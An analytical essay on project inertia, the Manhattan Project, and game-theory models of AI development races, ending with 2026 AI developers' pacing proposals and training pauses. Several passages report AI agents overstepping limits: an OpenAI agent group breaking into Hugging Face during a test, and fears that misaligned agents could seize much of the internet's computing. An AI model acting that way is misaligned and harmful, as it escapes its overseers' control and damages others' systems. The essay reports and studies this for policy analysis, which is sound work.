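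Nobody knows how many lives the unfinished work would have saved, but the Inquiry was more definite about early 2020. Its second report, in November 2025, called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 a lost month. The government ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The Inquiry cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England during the first wave, up to July, by about 23,000, or nearly half. Some of the people counted as saved might have caught the virus later. The Inquiry also thought that a lockdown might have been avoidable if milder measures had come sooner.

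Ministers had reasons to hesitate. A lockdown would cause certain and immediate harm, they had few tests to show how far the virus had spread, and some feared that the public would tire of restrictions that began too early. But waiting does harm much faster in an epidemic than in the factory, with its steady 2 percent. If infections double every three and a half days, a week's delay means four times as many people are infected when the measures start. The same ministers would also face the consequences of either choice, and those of waiting would be public within weeks. A short term of office therefore explains the neglect between 2016 and 2019 much better than it explains the hesitation in March 2020.

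## Projects that continue after their reason has gone

Organisational inertia is the tendency of a programme to continue as planned after the reason for it has weakened or gone. An official can postpone a precaution by doing nothing, and in the same way, a running programme continues unless someone acts to stop it.

Projects outlive their purpose for mostly ordinary reasons. A government approves money a year or more ahead, and contractors hire people to spend it. Those people build careers on the work and would need new jobs if it ended. Each department follows a schedule of tasks that rarely includes asking whether the whole programme still makes sense. The managers who might ask usually have orders to finish the project.

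Past spending adds to the pressure to continue, although it shouldn't, because it is a sunk cost, meaning money that no decision can recover. Suppose a project will cost 100 units and bring benefits of 150. After spending 80, its managers learn that the benefits will be only 15. They should stop, because finishing would cost another 20. If the benefits had fallen to 30 instead, they should finish, even though the project as a whole would lose 70. It can make sense to finish a nearly complete project that nobody would start today, so continuing one doesn't show that its managers were irrational.

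### Escalating commitment

*Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested whether people invest more in a failing choice because they made it themselves. In a role-playing exercise, 240 business students divided a company's investment money. Some made the first investment decision themselves, while others took over from a manager who had made it. Staw told some students that the first choice had gone well and others that it had gone badly, then asked them all to invest again. Students invested the most in the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had failed. Psychologists call this escalating commitment.

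The title comes from a song about the Vietnam War. In July 1965 an adviser warned President Johnson that once American forces suffered large casualties, the country could not stop before achieving all its objectives without being humiliated. He thought humiliation was more likely than success, even after terrible losses.

Staw's experiment has replicated poorly. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one failed replication and one with mixed results. The failed one, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, with its plan recorded in advance, found "partial support" (*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, 2025). Even when escalation does appear, it isn't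 necessarily a mistake, because a division with poor results may be the one that most needs money.

People may also persist to protect their reputation. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 people and concludes that decision-makers are trusted more when they stick with a failing course. If so, a manager who cancels a bad project saves the organisation money but loses some personal standing. Advice to ignore sunk costs would not remove that loss, because it lies in the future.

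A common remedy is to give later decisions to someone who did not make the first one. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found support for it only under some conditions. A new manager doesn't need to defend the original choice, but inherits the same staff, contracts and orders. These probably explain more of the inertia in a large programme than the need to defend a past choice, an effect that psychologists can't reliably reproduce.

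### The end of the German threat

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a good test because its original reason was clear. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, warned the government that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon. They thought the most effective answer to a German bomb was threatening to use a similar one. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due.

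Compton had seen no intelligence on German work and was assuming that German scientists knew what the Americans knew. That was reasonable at the time. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb, so it had the industrial capacity to try. But in 1942, just as the Americans began to build, the Germans decided that a bomb would take too much effort and gave the work a lower priority. The Allies discovered this only gradually:

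| Date | What Allied officials learned or said | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concluded that the German programme was going nowhere and told the Manhattan Project. | General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, replied that he could not accept this as final. |
| June 1944 | Secretary of War Henry Stimson described the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense. | The project's workforce reached its peak that month, at about 125,000. |
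| November 1944 | Papers from Strasbourg indicated that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. | Groves waited for confirmation. |
| Spring 1945 | The Allies captured German scientists and materials, and Germany surrendered. | The work continued, with Japan as the target. |

The Strasbourg papers came from Alsos, an American mission that followed the troops across Europe to find out how far Germany had got toward an atomic bomb. According to The Concord Review's *a german bomb* (2023), Alsos agents pulled unburned scraps of scientific papers from a stove chimney and took the files of the leading physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who was away. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, as later calling this evidence "irrefutable" and saying it came eight months before the first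 American test. He was less sure at the time and looked for confirmation before he trusted his conclusion.

Groves had a fair argument for caution. A German bomb would have done so much damage that even a 1 percent chance of one was more than enough to justify action. He wrote in January 1944 that officials first had to explain away repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, as well as its scientists' early interest in the subject. But intelligence officers can hardly prove that a secret programme does not exist, so almost nothing short of Germany's defeat could have met his standard. Groves wanted the project to continue and also decided how much proof it would take to stop it, as did the NASA managers who put a similar burden on the engineers who wanted to delay Challenger.

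### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944 with the British team. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 article, he recalls Groves remarking at a dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. This shocked Rotblat, because the Soviet Union was an ally and losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany. He stayed anyway, and *Joseph Rotblat* quotes his explanation that the Germans might still have found a shortcut.

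Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British team, told Rotblat what Alsos had found. Chadwick had presumably heard it from Groves, according to The New York Review of Books, whose writer had corresponded with Rotblat. Rotblat then asked to leave. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos produced a thick file of accusations that he was planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets by parachute. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, but the officer still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. His official reason was worry about his wife in Poland, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

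Rotblat appears to have been the only scientist who left because the project had lost its purpose, and security rules prevented him from telling the colleagues most likely to agree. These rules followed a restriction from 1941, when Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, told the atomic scientists on President Roosevelt's instructions not to consider or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a large mistake, since the scientists were thinking harder about the bomb's consequences than the politicians were. The restriction also meant that people whose job was to complete the project were left to decide whether it still had a purpose.

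Rotblat later listed the reasons he had heard for staying. The most frequent was curiosity. Scientists wanted to see whether their predictions would come true, and meant to discuss the bomb's use after the test. Others thought it could save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide. He was writing 40 years later about colleagues he disagreed with, so his account may be unfair to them, but it suggests that few stayed because they still believed in a German bomb.

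The war with Japan makes it harder to call this an ignored conclusion. By the end of 1944 the project had spent more than half of its eventual $1.83 billion, much of it on plants that now existed. Even an official who ignored the money already spent could have thought the bomb worth finishing because it might shorten a war that was killing people every day. The news from Strasbourg was therefore a reason to reconsider the project, but not clearly a reason to stop it, because building a weapon to deter Hitler is different from building one to drop on a country that had no such weapon. Bush had already told Roosevelt in June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind.

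One purpose gradually replaced the other, and by mid-1945 officials were mostly discussing how to use the bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard reported that James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason and says it was the sunk cost fallacy, vanity, or killing civilians to win votes. Szilard was campaigning against Byrnes's position, so his report isn't neutral, and it can't show how much the money influenced President Truman. But the worry was realistic for a politician, because the money had been spent and Congress had yet to ask about it.

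### How long the monopoly would last

*Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how, as the fear of a German bomb faded, many of the project's scientists began to worry about what would follow the war. They foresaw an arms race with the Soviet Union. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, explained this concern in the Franck Report. In a passage reprinted by Grimm Gallery, the committee concedes that the United States was ahead of other countries but adds that the fundamental facts were "a subject of common knowledge". Russian scientists understood them too. The committee therefore expected other countries to catch up within a few years, however well the Americans kept their secrets.

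Glenn Seaborg, a member of the Franck Committee, told the Academy of Achievement that the committee recommended showing the bomb to Japanese observers on an uninhabited island before using it on people. Four senior scientists who advised the government considered a demonstration and reluctantly concluded that none would work. A July 1945 petition from Szilard and 69 others never reached Truman. It asked him to give Japan the full surrender terms and a chance to accept them, and to weigh the risk of starting an arms race.

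Bush and his deputy, James Conant, also expected the American lead to be short. Groves expected it to last much longer because he put more weight on industry and raw materials. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought the first Soviet bomb was most likely some years away. The Soviet Union tested one that August, four years after Hiroshima.

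The scientists were right, though partly for reasons they didn't know. Ord cites estimates that spies saved the Soviet programme one to two years. The most valuable of them, Klaus Fuchs, worked at Los Alamos and passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Uranium captured in Germany also brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. Without the spies, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still only five or six years after Hiroshima, so the committee's argument holds. But Groves was wrong to rely on ore, because low-grade uranium is common and a determined government could mine it.

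### Whether a better policy was available

The length of the monopoly mattered because it determined how much the United States would give up by sharing control of the bomb. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year of monopoly is worth 1 unit and avoiding an arms race is worth 40. An offer to share ends the monopoly whether or not the other side cooperates. If the monopoly would otherwise last 20 years, the offer is worthwhile only if the chance of a lasting agreement is above 50 percent. If it would last four years, a chance above 10 percent is enough. Someone who put the chance at 25 percent would therefore make the offer if they expected the monopoly to last four years, but not if they expected it to last 20.

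The physicist Niels Bohr proposed such an offer in 1944. He wanted to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it and make them partners in controlling it. According to Ord, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but Churchill rejected the idea without seriously considering it. Roosevelt then signed a note with Churchill that turned it down, so he may have been less convinced than Bohr hoped. Ord argues that the plan had little downside, since Soviet spies already had the secrets. Neither leader knew that, and Ord accepts that it is unclear whether the plan was wise given what they knew.

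In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have owned the dangerous materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites an earlier study's interpretation that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe found that radical schemes of this kind could win broad support, but that the support was sometimes "tenuous and cynical" (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

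Historians disagree about whether any agreement was possible. Those who think the Americans lost a chance can point out that by early 1945 Soviet intelligence knew the Americans and British were buying up the world's uranium, which looked like an attempt to shut their ally out. An offer before then might have met with less suspicion than one made after Hiroshima. Sceptics reply that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans said, and that he would never have let foreign inspectors travel freely in the Soviet Union. Stalin never received an early offer, so historians can't tell from the documents how he would have responded to one.

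The short estimate mattered even if no agreement was possible. A government that expects to lose its nuclear monopoly within a few years has reason not to base its diplomacy and defence plans on that monopoly, and to think early about how two nuclear powers could avoid a war.

### Assumptions that nobody rechecked

Ord found the same neglect in the technical work, where several programmes made an early mistake and did not return to it:

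| Programme | Mistaken assumption | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would in fact have made it fizzle. | British scientists pointed out the error after two years. |
| Soviet Union | A reactor needs an even mixture of uranium and the material that slows the neutrons. | Spies reported in 1943 that other countries were using a better design. |
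| Britain | Graphite is unsuitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. | The Americans corrected the measurement. |
| Germany | Graphite is unsuitable. | Nobody corrected it, and the Germans relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies sabotaged. |

None of these steps was very difficult, and every correction came from another country's programme. This is some evidence that outsiders should check a project's assumptions, although four examples from one technology can't show how often insiders catch their own mistakes.

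The Manhattan Project did examine one basic premise carefully. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Compton thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take that risk, and the scientists calculated until they were satisfied that it could not happen. Ord praises them for taking the danger seriously but notes that secrecy ruled out any external review. He suggests that the project should have had a separate team to make the best case against going ahead. Such a team could also have asked in late 1944 what purpose the bomb still served.

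Ord doesn't claim that better information about a rival always slows a race. Some American scientists might have stopped work if they had learned in 1942 that Germany was giving up, but the Germans would probably have expanded their own programme if they had known how much the Americans were doing. Ignorance could also make matters worse. In 1943 American scientists began theoretical work on radioactive poisons because they wrongly feared that Germany might already have a working reactor and could contaminate Allied food.

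### Limits of the comparison with AI

Ord wrote the study partly for AI developers. Spies leaked secrets from Los Alamos within about two months to two years, and Ord concludes that a leading AI developer probably can't count on a long lead in which to make its system safe, so safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the work. Ord also warns that events will not unfold the same way twice, and compares the history to another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than a map.

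Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, and found that their writers repeatedly acknowledge the same differences between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that governments controlled from early on, and their materials are physical and scarce. AI has uses across the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is easy to copy and hard to detect. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Hatz argues that the comparison can still supply concepts, warnings and bold proposals, none of which require the technologies to be closely alike. This is a reasonable case for studying nuclear history, but a review of how writers use an analogy can't show that their advice is correct.

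The Manhattan Project had one customer and one original purpose, so historians can identify roughly when that purpose disappeared. An AI company may say that it must build powerful systems before a less careful rival does, but it also has products to sell and investors to repay. If the rival dropped out, the commercial reasons would remain, making it harder to notice that the first reason had gone.

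## Races in which no one will slow down alone

A developer with a close rival may sincerely agree that everyone should slow down and still continue at full speed. If slowing down alone would help the rival win and leave the danger in place, each developer can choose sensibly and still end up with a result that both think is worse than if they had both slowed down.

### Two countries and one prize

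*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military work. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other will choose. Exactly one country builds AGI first and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives a smaller payoff *B* from using the technology later. If either chooses the faster pace, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the harm from disasters such as losing control of the system.

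Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *c* is 10, and a careful country has a 20 percent chance of beating one that races. These are the expected payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 60 for each | 26 for this country, 74 for the rival |
| This country races | 74 for this country, 26 for the rival | 50 for each |

Each country would rather they both hold back, for 60 each, than both race, for 50 each. But racing raises a country's payoff from 60 to 74 if its rival holds back, and from 26 to 50 if its rival races, so each country races whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about the danger won't help, since both countries already know every number in the table. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) credits Robyn Dawes with the point that such dilemmas persist even when everyone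 fully understands the harm.

Inspections don't help either if the countries choose only once, because a country that could see its rival holding back would still gain 14 units by racing. They become useful when the countries choose repeatedly, because each can then make its restraint depend on the other's. In a second version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each period. Suppose both countries agree to hold back, and each will race permanently if it catches the other cheating. Ignoring interim profits, a country that cheats gets 74 if AGI arrives before its rival notices, and 50 if it doesn't, because both then race. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival notices is above about 42 percent.

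Faster inspections shorten the interval and strengthen the agreement. The agreement weakens as AGI gets closer, which is also when an unsafe system would do the most harm. Abraham and colleagues also account for the profits countries earn in the meantime, and find that restraint is easier to sustain if a careful pace is more profitable. That may be plausible for a country, but companies mostly make money by selling the newest model.

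The table changes differently if the shared disaster is worse. With *c* at 30, a country that races alone gets only 54, so it would rather hold back if its rival does. If the rival races, holding back brings 6 and racing brings 30. Each country now wants to do whatever the other does. This happens once *c* passes 24, a country's gain from a better chance of winning (0.3 × (100 − 20)).

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, explains this kind of game as a stag hunt. Two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each would rather catch a rabbit alone than wait for a partner who won't help. Hunting together and hunting separately are both stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on trust. With *c* at 30, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. With *c* at 60, the threshold falls to 40 percent,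 so in this game a greater danger makes restraint easier.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind. It argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing, such as that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also imply that a race is extremely dangerous, partly because it could start a war between great powers. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

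This is a hopeful conclusion, but both governments have to reach it, because one sceptical government is enough to undo the agreement. If one puts *c* at 10 and the other at 60, the first will race regardless. If the second realises this, it will race too, even though it thinks the danger is enormous.

### Racing to the precipice

Developers can also decide how many precautions to skip, and Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, build their model around that choice. It has five parts:

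- Capability: each team's skill at building AI is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
- Safety: each team chooses a level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Winner: the team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds AI first.
- Disaster: the winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
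- Enmity: a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows every team's capability, and the best team is 0.3 ahead of the next. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − 0.3. Winning is then worth about *s* − 0.3 to the second team, since that is the chance its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team will therefore let the leader win only if *s* is no higher than 0.3/*e*.

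The leader's safety level is the size of its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 if *e* is 1, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If *e* is 0.5, it can keep a safety level of 0.6, and if *e* is 0.3 or less, it can be completely safe. The best team always wins, but it takes more risk when its rival is close and bitter.

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the average risk under three assumptions about what teams know. These are some of the results, in percent:

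| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0 | 33 | 42 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 2 | 0 | 19 | 23 |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60 | 67 | 67 |

The risk is lowest in every row when the teams know nothing. Such a team has to choose a single safety level for all the situations it might be in. Lowering that level helps only when the team would otherwise lose narrowly, and it makes a disaster more likely whenever the team would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose from cutting safety, because it would rarely win otherwise. If all the teams turn out to be weak, the winner is dangerous. When all the teams know everything, even strong ones take risks if they know the race is close.

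Public knowledge can also reassure a team that is far ahead, which is why it does less harm than private knowledge in the third row. More teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, having many teams reduces the danger because it makes a weak winner less likely.

Inspections help in the RAND model because they show whether a rival is racing, whereas information does harm here because it shows teams how capable their rivals are. An inspector who reported only whether a company was taking the agreed precautions would be useful in both models. In practice, it may be hard to report one without revealing the other. For example, a monitor who measures how much computing power a laboratory uses learns something about its capability as well as its pace. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge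 that secrecy about capability makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the model assumes that each unit of safety sets a team back by one unit of capability, that the teams all dislike each other equally and that none can negotiate. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores with each new model, so they are probably closer to the case in which everyone knows how capable each team is, though the scores don't show what a rival has not yet released.

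### Why the cost of disaster cancels out

The RAND model gives some hope that rivals would stop if the danger were frightening enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), Tan argues that they would not, at least once a race is under way.

Two players are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Let *V* be its value to the winner, *π* the chance that it does what its developers intend, *D* the cost of a disaster to each player, and *I* the cost of deploying. In the simplest case, the winner takes the whole prize. The expected payoff is

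*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I* for deploying first, and −(1 − *π*)*D* for letting the rival deploy first.

Subtracting one from the other leaves *πV* − *I*, so *D* has disappeared. Each player suffers the same disaster whoever causes it, and its size therefore gives neither a reason to wait. With *V* at 60, *π* at 0.5 and *I* at 10, the results are:

| Cost of disaster (*D*) | Deploy first | Let the rival deploy first | Advantage of deploying first |
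|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 20 |
| 200 | −80 | −100 | 20 |
| 1,000 | −480 | −500 | 20 |

Every option in the table is a loss, and in every row the player does better by deploying. Tan calls this the suicide region. It covers all values of *V* high enough to make deploying better than following but too low to make deploying worthwhile in itself. The region runs from 20 to 120 if *D* is 100, and from 20 to 220 if *D* is 200. A greater danger therefore widens the range of values at which rational players deploy something they expect to harm them.

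Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence. If neither nuclear power strikes first, both survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger each side's reason to wait. In the AGI race, a player who waits is still exposed to the rival's mistakes.

The result concerns the size of a disaster and doesn't apply in the same way to its probability. If the players learn that AGI has only a 10 percent chance of working, instead of 50 percent, the expected prize falls to 6, less than the deployment cost of 10, so they would wait. Evidence that safety methods are failing could therefore slow the race even in Tan's model, because a player whose system doesn't work wins nothing.

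The result depends mostly on the assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if this player waits. If the rival instead deploys with probability *r*, and both get 0 if neither deploys, the expected loss from waiting is only *r*(1 − *π*)*D*, so *D* no longer cancels. Deploying first is then better only if *r* is above 60 percent when *D* is 100, 80 percent when *D* is 200, and 96 percent when *D* is 1,000. A player with any real doubt about the rival's intentions should become more cautious as the danger grows, much as in the stag hunt. Tan defends the assumption on the grounds that the RAND model covers the decision to start a race, while this one covers a race in which everyone already expects the other side to accelerate. That describes the difference fairly, but it means the model assumes the mistrust that a negotiator would try to reduce.

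A second assumption is that the rival's AGI would be no safer if it came later. But in Tan's equations, *π* rises as developers spend longer on safety research. If waiting gave the rival time to raise *π* from 0.5 to 0.6, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 20 to 10 when *D* is 100, and to zero when *D* is 200.

The players may also disagree about who is safer. Someone who thinks the rival's chance of success is only 0.4 has another reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It raises the advantage of deploying from 20 to 30 when *D* is 100, and to 40 when *D* is 200. The people who most fear a disaster and most trust their own precautions therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Founders of safety-minded laboratories reason similarly. A rival equally sure of its own precautions would hurry too.

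Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs, and proposes two ways to change them. One is to share the prize. If the loser received 40 percent of it, the players in the example would wait unless *V* were above 100. The other is to make developers post a deposit, which they would lose if they deployed an unsafe system. In the example, a deposit of 40 units would be enough to make a player wait. To make the players as cautious as a planner who cared about both of them, the deposit would have to be twice *D*. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and recommends the deposit mainly for disasters that people would survive.

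Inspections have the same weakness here as in the RAND model. A leader who learns from them that its rival is years behind can stop to work on safety, but a laggard who learns that the leader is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize.

### Anthropic's changed commitment

The models treat countries or companies as single players with fixed payoffs, but real developers publish promises, answer to employees and change their minds. In 2026 several developers said more openly than before that their restraint depended on what their rivals did.

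Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have as its models become more capable. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

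This rule resembles the leader's best choice when all capabilities are public, which is to be careful when its lead is large and less careful as it shrinks. If every developer adopted the rule, at most one would be far enough ahead to pause, and in a close race none would be. The rule also gives a company that doesn't want to pause a reason to describe its lead as small.

There is a reasonable defence of making the promise conditional. If a company stops and an equally capable rival carries on, the danger may hardly change, and the more careful company loses its influence. A promise that the company would break under pressure might also be worse than none, because governments could rely on it instead of making rules. But an unconditional promise had some value that a conditional one lacks. In a stag hunt, where each side gains from cooperating only if the others do too, someone has to be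 willing to commit first. A company that will stop only when it is ahead gives its rivals little reason to stop too.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

In July, AI company employees titled an open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of the next AI systems since about the summer, and that the breach of Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

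Amodei thought calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk because researchers can study today's models directly, and he has the authority to act on that strategic conclusion.

His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, to check whether the company was following its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and left the other two until others would join.

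The payoff table would lead us to expect this division. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down, and Amodei presents it as the step that would let others verify a slowdown. If evaluators report on precautions without revealing how capable a company's unreleased AI systems are, they would supply the kind of information that helps in both models of the race. The plan is therefore better designed than a simple appeal for restraint, but its first step doesn't require anyone to slow down.

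Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, replied that he agreed about pacing and that his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

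Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would do little about either of Amodei's reasons for a slowdown, because AI speeds up AI research inside the laboratories and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

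When rivals say they support slowing down, that is weak evidence that they will. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that intends to race loses nothing by agreeing that everyone should stop, and gains if its rivals believe it. In a stag hunt, the same statement could be sincere and useful, because each side wants to know that the other is willing. Altman's promise on evaluators is better evidence, since outsiders can check whether he keeps it.

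In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives make the danger worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would suit the company in front. This is a good reason to have somebody else set the limits, but it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Judging by the models, the leader is also the company best placed to be careful.

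Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given China some grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted any slowdown to keep the United States and its allies ahead, and supported restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China. China would have to accept second place under such an agreement. In Tan's model, that is a very poor offer unless the winner also promises to share the prize.

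### What followed

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He also proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and pacing the frontier more generally. Developers can't easily slow down alone, but a law would bind their competitors at the same time. The problem of foreign rivals would remain, because the law would apply only to companies within the country's jurisdiction.

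The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but thinks companies have not given them everything that "employee-like access" implied, because they still want to protect their intellectual property. This fits a difficulty that also appears in the models, which is that evaluators need a great deal of information to confirm that a company is being careful, and much of that information is valuable to the company's rivals.

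thezvi also questions Amodei's statement that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei gives three grounds for it: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that developers can make it safe. Only the first depends on what rivals do. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause if every relevant party joined it.

In the payoff table, both countries prefer mutual restraint, and the only obstacle is that neither can rely on the other. If Amodei would reject even a universal pause, Anthropic opposes a pause because it disagrees with the people who want one, not because of its rivals. He does say that everyone should go more slowly, so the game-theory models apply to the pace of development, but they can't explain why a company declines to support a complete halt that it thinks would be a mistake.

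Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy also complicates the idea of a saviour premium. He denies that the company is hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Its aim, he writes, is a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts good practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice, and says those companies then take more interest in it. If so, caution can be commercially rewarded. The RAND model allows for this by including profits made along the way, but the other two models leave it out. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi replies that a company can set a good example from second place, which Amodei partly accepts. Amodei's belief that authoritarian states must not get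 there first is also the usual saviour's argument, applied to countries instead of companies.

### Pauses that developers made alone

Dasdan observed at the end of 2025 that voluntary pauses did not happen. The following year, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. The Associated Press reported that in late September, after further incidents with its agents, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

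No treaty or law required these pauses, and neither company waited for all its rivals to stop. The pauses show that a developer can slow down alone despite competition. A strict reading of the payoff table, in which each side races whatever the other does, is therefore wrong about these companies.

Part of this is consistent with the models. Tan's result depends on everyone sharing the harm equally, but when a company's agents attack somebody, that company takes most of the blame and legal risk and has to do most of the repairs. This gives it a private reason to stop, as the deposit that Tan proposes would. A pause of a few weeks may also be a small sacrifice if it is unlikely to decide who wins, and a developer that can't control its agents may have trouble selling them.

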